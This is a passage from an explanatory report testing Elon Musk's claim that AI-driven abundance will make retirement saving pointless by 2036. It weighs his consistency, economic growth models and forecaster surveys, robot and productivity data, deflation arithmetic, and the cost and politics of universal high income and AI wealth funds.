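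His charitable giving is harder to reconcile with his claim. Money that will be useless in 2036 can buy vaccines and school meals in 2026, so someone who believes the claim should give it away as quickly as he sensibly can. Landymore reports that the Musk Foundation has nearly $15 billion in assets and that in 2023 it fell $421 million short of the minimum it had to give away. He adds that much of its money has gone to organisations with close ties to Musk and his businesses. InternetUA mentions a more generous promise, to give every child in the United States one SpaceX share, but this also fits poorly with the claim because a share is a form of saving. It was unclear whether Musk would follow through.

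Dellinger's other example is Musk's time at the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which set out to cut waste and eventually the national debt. Dellinger asks why anyone would care about the debt if superintelligence was about to wipe it out. If Musk did believe this, it is hard to see what he thought the cuts were for. Dellinger cites estimates that about 300,000 people lost their jobs because of the cuts and 780,000 died, mostly through the loss of health programmes. Such estimates of deaths depend heavily on modelling.

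Musk had partly answered this when he told Walter Isaacson in October that only AI and robots could solve the national debt. His phrase "I came to the conclusion" suggests that he changed his mind after trying to cut spending. Dellinger allows that this may be so, and also that Musk may have needed to see AI speed up before he felt confident.

A change of mind can't fully explain this, because Musk was already giving abundance an 80 percent chance in May 2024, before DOGE existed. He could say that reducing the country's debt was sensible insurance against the other 20 percent, but that risk would be an equally good reason for a household to save.

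His answer on the debt also conflicts with his forecast of falling prices. If output grows tenfold, as he predicted in March, and prices fall by 90 percent, the economy stays the same size in dollars. Tax receipts also stay the same at the same tax rates, and the government still owes $40 trillion. People who were ten times richer could accept higher taxes, so the debt would be easier to bear, but growth would not have eliminated it. Growth alone would shrink the debt relative to the economy only if output grew much faster than prices fell.

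Hypocrisy is evidence about what Musk believes, not about whether abundance will come. If he doesn't believe his forecast, his confidence is no reason to accept it. Readers should judge it on the technical and economic evidence whether or not he believes it.

Nate Soares agrees with Musk that saving for retirement is pointless, but their forecasts about AI can't both be right. Soares, a former Google engineer, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. VnExpress reports that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years because he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that humanity will no longer exist in another ten. He has acted on his forecast at his own expense, which Musk has not done, but few readers would conclude from his sincerity that he must be right.

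### Who pays if Musk is wrong

In his harshest passage, Dellinger theorizes that Musk does not care what happens to his readers, and knows that if his prediction failed, they would spend their old age in poverty while he would be unaffected. Nobody can check whether Musk cares, but Dellinger is right about who would be harmed, and that is a better reason for caution than anything in the argument about hypocrisy.

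Musk would lose money if the AI boom failed, because his wealth is in companies whose value depends partly on it. IBTimes UK's headline on 2 November put his fortune at $868.5 billion, about $48 billion less than Forbes had reported a few days earlier. The two figures may come from different lists, though a fortune held in shares can easily fall by that much. He could lose 90 percent of it and still have about $90 billion. A retired worker who had taken his advice would have a pension but no savings, and many people need both to pay the rent comfortably.

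A forecaster who will suffer for a mistake has a reason to check the dates and mention the exceptions. Musk would suffer little if he were wrong, and his post gives no date or exceptions. That doesn't make him less likely to be right about robots, a subject he knows well, but readers should not treat his remark as advice, as they might if his own pension depended on it. Bessent, who ran a hedge fund before he joined the government, is in much the same position. So are the wealthy senators, but if Ricketts is wrong, people who follow his advice to save will end up with money they didn't need.

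Dellinger also blames business leaders for making it hard to save, by closing company pensions, weakening unions and holding down wages. He is less clear about what follows from this. Someone who can't afford to save gains nothing, except perhaps some comfort, from hearing that saving is pointless, and will depend more than anyone on the public payments Musk predicts.

### What savers believe and do

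The argument would be more urgent if people were already saving less because of AI, but the coverage of the October post contains very little evidence on whether they are. Terzo cites survey results, but they concern how much workers and retirees rely on Social Security. Dellinger, Pavithran, PCWPlus and InternetUA cite no poll on whether people expect AI to make saving unnecessary, and no figures on contributions or withdrawals.

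The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The user whose post Musk answered was at least half joking. Soares did stop saving, but about ten years ago, long before Musk commented on retirement, and because he expects a disaster. A person who stopped paying in $10,000 a year in 2016, and would have earned 4 percent after inflation, is about $120,000 poorer today. A 50 percent chance of extinction only halves the expected benefit of saving, which justifies saving less but not stopping altogether.

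Views and comments can't replace a poll of public opinion. The view count shows that the post was widely seen, and the comments came from people who felt strongly enough to write them. Many of those who saw the post were outside the United States or had no retirement account.

Even if Musk's claim led people to save less, the effect would be hard to spot in the savings data. Many employers enrol workers in a 401(k) automatically, so people who lose faith in saving may keep contributing for years because they would have to opt out to stop. A fall in contributions could also have other causes, such as higher rents or the loss of jobs to AI. A convincing study would compare people with similar jobs and incomes but different expectations about AI, and check whether the optimists had cut their contributions.

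## Whether AI could make goods abundant and cheap, and how soon

In March 2026, Musk forecast tenfold growth in ten years, or about 26 percent a year, which is the closest he has come to saying how much abundance he means. The US economy usually grows 2 or 3 percent a year. China sustained roughly 10 percent for three decades, partly by adopting techniques other countries had already developed.

Economists don't rule out such rates, and several of their models of AI produce them. They disagree about whether the conditions in those models will ever hold, and hardly any expect them to by 2036.

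### How growth could speed up

A country that doubles its machines but not its workforce normally does not double its output, because it lacks the workers to run the extra machines. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, output would depend on machines alone. Economists write this as Y = BK, where Y is annual output, K is the stock of machines, buildings and computers, and B is the annual output per dollar of that stock.

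Robots could then build more robots, at a speed that depends on how much of its output the country puts back into machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, starts its simulations with a country that invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and gets 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital. If machines did all the work there, the capital stock would grow by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year.

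Replacing every worker with machines would not cause explosive growth by itself. To reach 26 percent growth, the machines would have to become, for example, twice as productive while the country invested about 39 percent of its output instead of 20. Companies could fund much of that investment from profits, but that is still saving, so the country would have to save much more than usual in the years before abundance.

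AI could also raise B by doing research, and most of the hope for very fast growth rests on this. Better ideas make better machines, which produce more output, which pays for more research. Human researchers struggle to sustain this cycle because ideas get harder to find. In the equation that Jones and Tonetti use, each time the stock of ideas doubles, research effort must rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. A country might be able to achieve such increases more often by running more AI researchers than by training more scientists.

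Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They still put the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century at only about even, assuming AI automates nearly everything. Their review strongly supports the idea that AI could cause such growth, but offers only weak support for Musk's date.

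### Why slow tasks could hold everything back

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that whole economies have what economists call weak links, components whose failure can undo the work of all the others. A failed rubber seal, for example, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although almost every other part worked. In the same way, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his best evidence. A desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent.

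Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. When σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit the total however plentiful the rest become.

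Software is about 2 percent of US output. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good software adds only about 2 percent to GDP. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI takes over all cognitive tasks, which they estimate make up a third of the economy, and does them with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output still rises by less than a fifth.

The result is very sensitive to σ, however. The same automation raises output by half at σ = 0.5 and more than triples it at 0.75. The calculation also leaves the displaced office workers idle. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent, still far below a tenfold increase. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the lower figure, which leaves them idle, is probably the better guide to the short run, but it understates what the economy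 could eventually produce with these workers.

The remaining tasks would also become relatively expensive. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Mozart's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen, or they will leave. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, has helped make schools and hospitals more expensive while televisions got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some tasks for several decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, and a lot of retirement savings pays for that kind of work.

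Jones and Tonetti then run two simulations. In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite result means that the equations no longer describe a real economy, so it is not a forecast. Even this simulation, which they call extreme, has no decade of 26 percent growth before 2040.

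The paper's historical estimates rest on shaky measurements. It used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, a step it calls "heroic". In its main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The paper is therefore better evidence that bottlenecks matter than evidence for any particular year.

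Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to these bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but still predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he expects automation earlier than Jones does. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even if people always insist on human nurses and teachers, output could rise enormously before the economy reaches that limit. A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), still produces runaway growth with bottlenecks in place if automation spreads through enough tasks quickly enough.

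The optimists are right that weak links delay fast growth without ruling it out, but a bottleneck from 2036 to 2056 would last the whole retirement of someone who is now 57.

### What would stay scarce

Some things stay scarce even if machines can do every task. Robots can build the castle that Musk promised in September, but they can't make more land overlooking the same bay. Flats near a good hospital are limited in the same way. When everyone is richer, people bid more for such places, so rents there could rise while nearly everything else gets cheaper.

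Energy is also scarce for now, and AI uses a lot of it. Economists consulted for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expect the spread of data centres to raise utility costs and meet local resistance. Solar power could eventually ease the shortage, but the panels, cables and data centres all need permission.

New products and projects often need government approval, and more intelligence would not obviously remove that delay. Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is a current example. The US road safety regulator sent Tesla 21 demands about how it had certified the car as meeting federal standards, according to Su (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days. Drug trials and building permits can take years. Governments could speed up these processes, and might if the rewards were large enough, but that would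 be a political decision.

People also want some goods because few others have them, such as an original Picasso or a seat at a cup final, and more output can't make those abundant. Most retirees can do without such goods, so they matter much less to them than land and care.

### What forecasters expect

The most careful recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy institutes), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

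Each person forecast what they expected to happen, and also what would happen to the economy if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid. "Rapid" meant AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, with robots that can help in any home or factory.

The typical forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5 percent a year to 2030. For the late 2040s, economists forecast 2.5 percent and AI experts 3.0 percent. The gap was wider in the rapid scenario, where economists expected 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s and AI experts expected 5.3 percent, with a plausible range among the experts of 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

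The table shows that none of these rates would bring Musk's kind of abundance within ten years. It applies each rate for as long as necessary, so it understates the wait under the forecasts that reach their rate only in the 2040s.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Output after ten years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, what they expect | 2.5% | 1.3 times | 93 years |
| Economists, rapid AI | 3.5% | 1.4 times | 67 years |
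| AI experts, rapid AI | 5.3% | 1.7 times | 45 years |
| AI experts, rapid AI, high end | 9.3% | 2.4 times | 26 years |
| Musk, March 2026 | 26% | 10 times | 10 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 30% | 14 times | 9 years |

A defender of Musk could fairly object to the survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and only 147 finished, so those who answered may not be representative. AI has also improved a great deal since February. And the "rapid" scenario falls short of Musk's benchmark of AI that exceeds all humans combined, so the experts didn't have to forecast growth with AI that capable. Some experts did forecast growth well above 10 percent.

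But better AI since February would not close most of the gap. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their data was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and the economists who granted rapid progress still forecast growth of 3.5 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the disagreement to AI researchers expecting human-level AI while most economists don't, but Karger and colleagues tested that explanation and found that it accounts for less than people assume.

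Estimates built up from individual tasks are also modest. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which draws on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, estimates that language models could raise productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, or under 2 percent a year. It multiplies the share of work that the models can affect (19.9 percent) by the average boost over the decade (175 percent) and by labour's share of costs (57 percent). The method leaves out robots and any speeding up of research, the two things Musk is counting on.

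A few people have put money on much faster growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise by 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling interpreted the odds as four to one against, or a 20 percent chance. Musk's forecast would require a rise well above 15 percent every year for a decade.

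### Robots and productivity in late 2026

Sales of humanoid robots are growing faster than the economy is in almost any forecast, though from a tiny base. Makers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). TechNode also reports a projection of 60,000 for the whole year and 500,000 a year by 2030. Fortune (2026) cites a more hopeful forecast from the research firm Omdia that annual shipments of advanced robots could pass a million by the early 2030s.

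Musk said in September that he expected a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. The projection of 500,000 implies growth of about 70 percent a year from 2026. If that pace continued to 2036, the world would have made about 29 million humanoids, fewer than one for every 250 people. Growth could be faster if robots built robots, but no factory works that way yet.

It is not clear how much useful work existing humanoid robots do. TechNode reports that more than 70 percent of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that over 60 percent went to entertainment and performance, or to research and producing training data. These figures could both be true if TechNode counts entertainment as a commercial use. Counterpoint's categories are more specific, and they suggest that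 most humanoids are still used for entertainment, research or producing training data.

Productivity has picked up, though. On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, revised up from 3.6 percent and the fastest since 2020. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, warns that the quarterly numbers are volatile. Productivity rose 2.4 percent over the full year. Annual growth has averaged 2.3 percent since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and about the same as the average since 1947.

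Output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.1 percent over the year. The abundance Musk describes is largely of physical goods, and there is no sign of it so far in American factories.

AI's clearest effect on the economy now is the money companies spend on it. Large banks expect US growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027 because AI investment is past its fastest growth, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) see little risk of a recession soon, but name a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next one.

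Growth could be slow in 2026 and still be fast by 2034. New technologies often take decades to show up in the statistics, and a stock of robots that multiplies every year would look negligible until near the end of the period. But slow growth now means that faster growth is needed later. If the economy grows at 2.5 percent a year until 2030, it would have to grow at 44 percent a year for the next six years to be ten times its present size by 2036.

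### Why Musk expects prices to fall

Musk bases his forecast of deflation on a comparison of output with the money supply. Economists relate the two with the equation MV = PY. M is the amount of money in the economy, and V is its velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar buys something newly produced. P is the average price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced. The two sides are equal by definition, because sellers receive everything that buyers spend.

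Suppose a country has $20 trillion of money and each dollar changes hands 1.5 times a year, so people spend $30 trillion a year. Over ten years, output rises tenfold, or about 26 percent a year, while the amount of money and the rate at which it changes hands stay the same. People still spend $30 trillion a year but buy ten times as much, so prices must fall by 90 percent over the decade, or about 21 percent a year.

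At those prices, $10,000 kept in cash would buy what $100,000 buys today. Deflation is therefore an odd argument against saving, because it raises the value of each saved dollar even as it reduces the need for it. A person who believed Musk and spent the $10,000 on a holiday in 2026 would have given up ten such holidays in 2036. She might already have so much by then that she wouldn't want them, but that would depend on her having an income.

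Velocity would probably not stay fixed. If a car will cost a fifth less next year, many people will wait to buy one, and holding on to their money lowers V. If V halved, prices in the example would fall by 95 percent.

P is also only an average. A pensioner might spend $1,000 a month on goods and $1,000 on rent and care. If the goods fall in price by 90 percent and the rent and care don't fall at all, she is much better off but still has to find $1,100 a month.

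A central bank could stop the deflation. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 percent a year. If output rose tenfold in a decade and velocity stayed fixed, the Fed would have to let the money supply grow about twelvefold to hit that target. It could try cutting interest rates and buying bonds. If those methods were too weak, the government could send people cash that the Fed had created.

Cash payments would change how much the saver's $10,000 could buy. If they made the money supply ten times larger, prices would stay the same and the $10,000 would buy as much as it does today. If they made it twenty times larger, prices would double and the $10,000 would buy half as much. In January, Musk expected governments to expand the money supply faster. If he is right, a 90 percent fall in prices is less likely.

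Vinod Khosla, an investor who shares much of Musk's optimism, also expects deflation, but later. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla expects five years of rising productivity and cost cutting before "a deflationary decade".

There is no sign yet that AI is making goods abundant and cheap. According to ifeng, economists expect core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to be between 2.4 and 2.7 percent at the end of 2027. Central banks raise interest rates when they think prices are rising too fast, and Mutikani reported that the Fed was about to raise its rate to between 4.00 and 4.25 percent. Musk told Nikhil Kamath in November 2025 that output would outgrow the money supply within about three years, or by about late 2028. One early sign of abundance would be a lasting fall in unit labour costs, the pay that goes into each unit of output. They fell in the third quarter but rose by 1.8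 percent over the year.

### Musk's record on dates

Musk has made dated predictions about self-driving cars for a decade, and most of the early ones were badly wrong. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

His recent predictions about cars have missed by less. In October 2025 he expected robotaxis in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Tesla's earnings call. Tesla reported seven areas in its results for the second quarter of 2026. He also promised rides without a safety driver in parts of Austin, and those now exist. Su reports that by the end of September 2026 the taxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel,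 most of it in the previous three months. That total would average about three kilometres per car across a fleet of a million.

Musk has been wrong about how many robots Tesla would make, but roughly right about one production start date. He predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer that year, according to Omdia figures cited by Fortune. Tesla also said that its first production line would start before the end of 2026, and it did. The company announced the start on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

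Starting a robot production line is much easier than reaching large-scale production. In October 2025, Musk spoke of a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, as EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports. In a July call that AllMind transcribed, he gave a believable reason for the difficulty, which is that every part of the robot is new, so Tesla has had to create the supply chain or make the parts itself. Anyone trying to build a billion of these robots would have the same problem.

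His AI predictions have held up better. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Whether the first claim came true depends on what counts as smarter, and he was at least early. Still, AI has advanced quickly since then, so people who expected it to stall did worse. He has moved the date for the second claim to 2030 in his January podcast and to about 2031 in July, a much smaller delay than for his robotaxis.

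In these cases Musk was usually right about what engineers would eventually build but expected it too soon, and his errors were largest for products that had to be made in huge numbers. Abundance by 2036 would require making nearly everything in huge numbers. Lichtenberg quotes a social media commenter who guesses that Musk's predictions are usually 10 to 15 years too early. That is too harsh on his AI forecasts, but it isn't unreasonable for hardware on this scale. If Musk were off by that much this time, money would stop mattering between 2046 and 2051.

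## Whether everyone would receive a share

People pay for things with wages, income from property, or money from a government or relatives. If AI and robots could do every job more cheaply than people, hardly anyone could live on wages. A person who owned nothing would then depend on public payments or gifts, however much the machines produced.

If a machine can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for 50 cents, an employer won't pay a human bookkeeper much more than that, even in a very rich country. Falling prices would help her. If everything cost a tenth as much, $6,000 a year would buy what $60,000 buys today. But at 50 cents an hour, she would have to work 12,000 hours to earn $6,000, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year. She might do better in a job where customers insist on a person, though many others would be competing for those jobs.

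Contrary to a common argument, companies' need for customers does not guarantee that people will have money. The owners of machines can sell to each other and spend their profits on more machines. An economy could grow tenfold by building data centres, rockets and castles for people who already owned a lot. A supermarket chain might lobby for public payments because it would suffer if most of its customers lost their incomes, but a rocket company would have much less reason to.

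Widespread job losses could also damage the economy before anyone organised payments. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a scenario in which displaced workers spend less, businesses lose revenue and more borrowers default on their mortgages. It found no evidence of such widespread disruption as of July 2026.

### What Musk has specified

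Musk's answer is universal high income. When he used the phrase in Paris in 2024, he said there would be "no shortage of goods or services", Fox Business reported. In two posts in 2026, he added that the federal government would pay it in cash. In April he proposed "checks issued by the Federal government", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. In June he wrote that it would be better to "send money directly to the people from the Treasury", The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

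Musk has not named an amount. "High" could mean $40,000 a year or $400,000, and he has not said whether the payment would rise with prices or replace Social Security.

It is also unclear who would qualify. The Washington Times (2026) described the April proposal as payments to Americans displaced by AI, which fits Musk's reference to unemployment but not the word "universal". If only displaced workers qualified, someone who retired in 2034 without savings might get nothing beyond Social Security, because they would have no job to lose to AI.

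The Treasury can't send out money unless Congress has authorised the spending, so the payments would need a law. Particle.news' *Musk Calls for 'Universal High Income' Checks to Offset AI Job Losses*, an aggregator's summary of the April coverage, reports that Musk offered no plan for funding or running the payments and that neither the White House nor lawmakers took up the idea.

### What it would cost

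Suppose the government paid every adult $60,000 a year, more than twice the average Social Security benefit. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost about $16.2 trillion a year.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net national product* (2026) put the country's net output at $26.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025. This figure excludes output that only replaces worn-out machines and buildings, so it is roughly what Americans could consume each year without depleting them. The payments would take 62 percent of net output. Output in dollars has grown since then, largely because of inflation. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 8.0 percent before adjusting for inflation. A full year at that rate would lower the share only to 58 percent.

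The table gives the cost of several payments as a share of net output, in today's prices and with today's population.

| Payment per adult, per year | Total cost | Output as in 2025 | Output three times as large | Output ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.35 trillion | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| $25,000 | $6.75 trillion | 26% | 9% | 3% |
| $60,000 | $16.2 trillion | 62% | 21% | 6% |
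| $180,000 | $48.6 trillion | 187% | 62% | 19% |

Most of this would come on top of existing taxes. American governments already collect about a quarter of gross domestic product (GDP), which is about a fifth larger than net output. Paying everyone $60,000 out of taxes today would raise that share to more than three quarters. If output were three times as large, the share would be about 43 percent, close to what France collects now. A country three times as rich could therefore afford the payments, though the United States cannot afford them today.

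How long that takes depends on the growth rate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which is fast for the United States. If that pace continued, output would triple in about 26 years. At Musk's 26 percent, it would take less than five years.

If output tripled, average output per adult would be about $289,000, and a payment that stayed at $60,000 would no longer be especially high. A person living on it could buy plenty of manufactured goods, but others would outbid her for a flat near the hospital. To keep her relative position she would need $180,000, and the government would again have to spend 62 percent of net output on the payments.

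Some of the money would replace existing spending. Ending the pensions of the 54.8 million retired workers on Social Security would save about $1.4 trillion a year. People with good incomes would also return much of their payment in tax, which makes a basic income look far cheaper. Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* cites his study with Jack Rossbach, which found that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67 percent of GDP. That must be the cost after subtracting what people pay back, because it comes to only about $3,000 per adult, well below the poverty line.

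Widerquist's figure is encouraging for a country where most people still work. In the economy Musk predicts, few people would have wages to tax, so the net cost would be much closer to the full $16.2 trillion. The owners of the machines would have to pay most of it.

### Creating the money instead

In the April post that Fox Business quoted, Musk argued that the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots would raise output much faster than the money supply grew. He has made the same argument for several years, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. His logic is sound if people spend each dollar about as often as before, but whether inflation follows depends on how fast output and money each grow.

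The United States has roughly $22 trillion of money, counting cash and most bank deposits. Suppose the government created the full $16.2 trillion each year and taxed none of it back.

| After | Money supply | Prices if output grows 26% a year | Prices if output grows 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 times today's | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 years | 3.2 times | 1.6 times | 3.0 times |
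| 5 years | 4.7 times | 1.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 10 years | 8.4 times | 0.8 times | 6.5 times |

If Musk is right about growth, prices would first rise by about 60 percent, then fall below today's level by the tenth year. In the third year, the $60,000 payment would buy only what $37,000 buys today. That would be a bad time for it to lose value, since Musk expects unrest and job losses before the abundance. At ordinary growth rates, the payment would be worth about $9,200 in today's money after ten years. The government could reduce the inflation by waiting until output had grown before making the payments, but that would leave people without help in the meantime.

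Widerquist, who has advocated basic income for decades and wants it to be as large as the economy can sustain, calls Musk's prediction about inflation possible but "wishful thinking". He expects the government would have to tax richer people to stop total spending from exceeding what the economy can produce. The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal warned that the plan could bankrupt governments, according to Particle.news. The United States borrows in a currency it can create, so inflation is more likely there than bankruptcy.

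A much smaller proposal has met the same objection. In September, President Donald Trump promised $5,000 to each adult citizen if Republicans won the midterm elections. Axios' *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* (2026) estimated that the checks would add roughly $1 trillion in borrowing to a deficit of about $2 trillion, and warned that this could overheat the economy. A universal high income of $60,000 would be twelve times as large per person, and the government would have to pay it every year.

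### Khosla's condition

Vinod Khosla, the investor who also expects deflation, replied in July to Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. He wrote that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He linked to his 2024 essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which is mainly about who benefits from the technology, so he probably meant the politics of sharing the gains rather than governments blocking AI.

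As Lichtenberg summarises the essay, Khosla argues that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor and the internet made people's brainpower more useful, while AI can replace it. This replacement makes abundance possible, because expertise in medicine or law would no longer depend on a limited number of doctors and lawyers, but it would also push wages down. Khosla thinks a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, and that deflation could make inequality worse. He favours a universal basic income but does not predict that governments will adopt one. The result, he writes, depends on elected officials and "their willingness to tackle the severe redistribution problem".

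Khosla invests in AI and so has a reason to be optimistic about it, which gives his doubt about distribution some weight. He also agrees with Musk about what machines will be able to do, and his objection would hold even if every technical forecast in Musk's interviews came true.

There are good reasons to be more hopeful than Khosla about the politics. Congress sent most Americans three rounds of cheques in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic put millions out of work. Social Security already gives retired workers about 5 percent of net output. If output grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult $60,000 a year with about 6 percent of it. Voters who had lost their jobs would greatly outnumber the owners of AI companies, and even selfish owners might accept a tax of that size to avoid unrest.

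But workers would have less power than they had when Congress created Social Security. They could not strike if nobody needed their labour, and the government would no longer rely on taxing their wages. Their votes would still matter, but only as long as elections decide who controls the money. Past growth is not very reassuring either. Typical American incomes have risen since the 1970s, but more slowly than output. Widerquist is too gloomy when he says that most of the gains of the past fifty years went to the richest 1 percent and that the middle class lives no better than it did then.

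Congress might also act late. It has known about Social Security's funding gap for many years and has not closed it. People without savings would have the most trouble getting through a delay.

### Funds, taxes and gifts of stock

Governments could also give people part ownership of AI companies. The public would then receive some of the profits automatically, without Congress having to approve a new payment each year.

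The most detailed plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Newsday. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America a little over $1,000.

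That is about one sixtieth of the $60,000 in the example. To pay that much to every adult at the same rate, the fund would need $324 trillion, or 46 times what Sanders expects. AI companies could grow a great deal, but they could also lose value. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but a fund that owned half their stock would lose money along with the other shareholders, and the public's payments would shrink.

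The bill has little chance in the current Congress. Democrats are in the minority in both houses, and The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock* describes such proposals more as political statements than as a legislative threat. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

Some on the right also want public ownership. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*, reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity. Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead, and industry sources told Nolan to expect donations of 1 to 5 percent. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could pay citizens directly. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*,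 describes talks about giving the government a stake in the company.

Stakes of that size would be worth a lot to the government but little to each citizen. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts 2 percent of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. That is about $175 per American, and an annual payout of 5 percent would give each about $9.

The administration has not decided what to do with such shares. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump accounts. Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for a national wealth fund, and his administration has since taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum. Owning the shares does not by itself give anyone money. Alaska pays residents every year from a fund built on oil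 revenue, but Nolan notes that Alaska's assets are much simpler than shares in loss-making AI companies.

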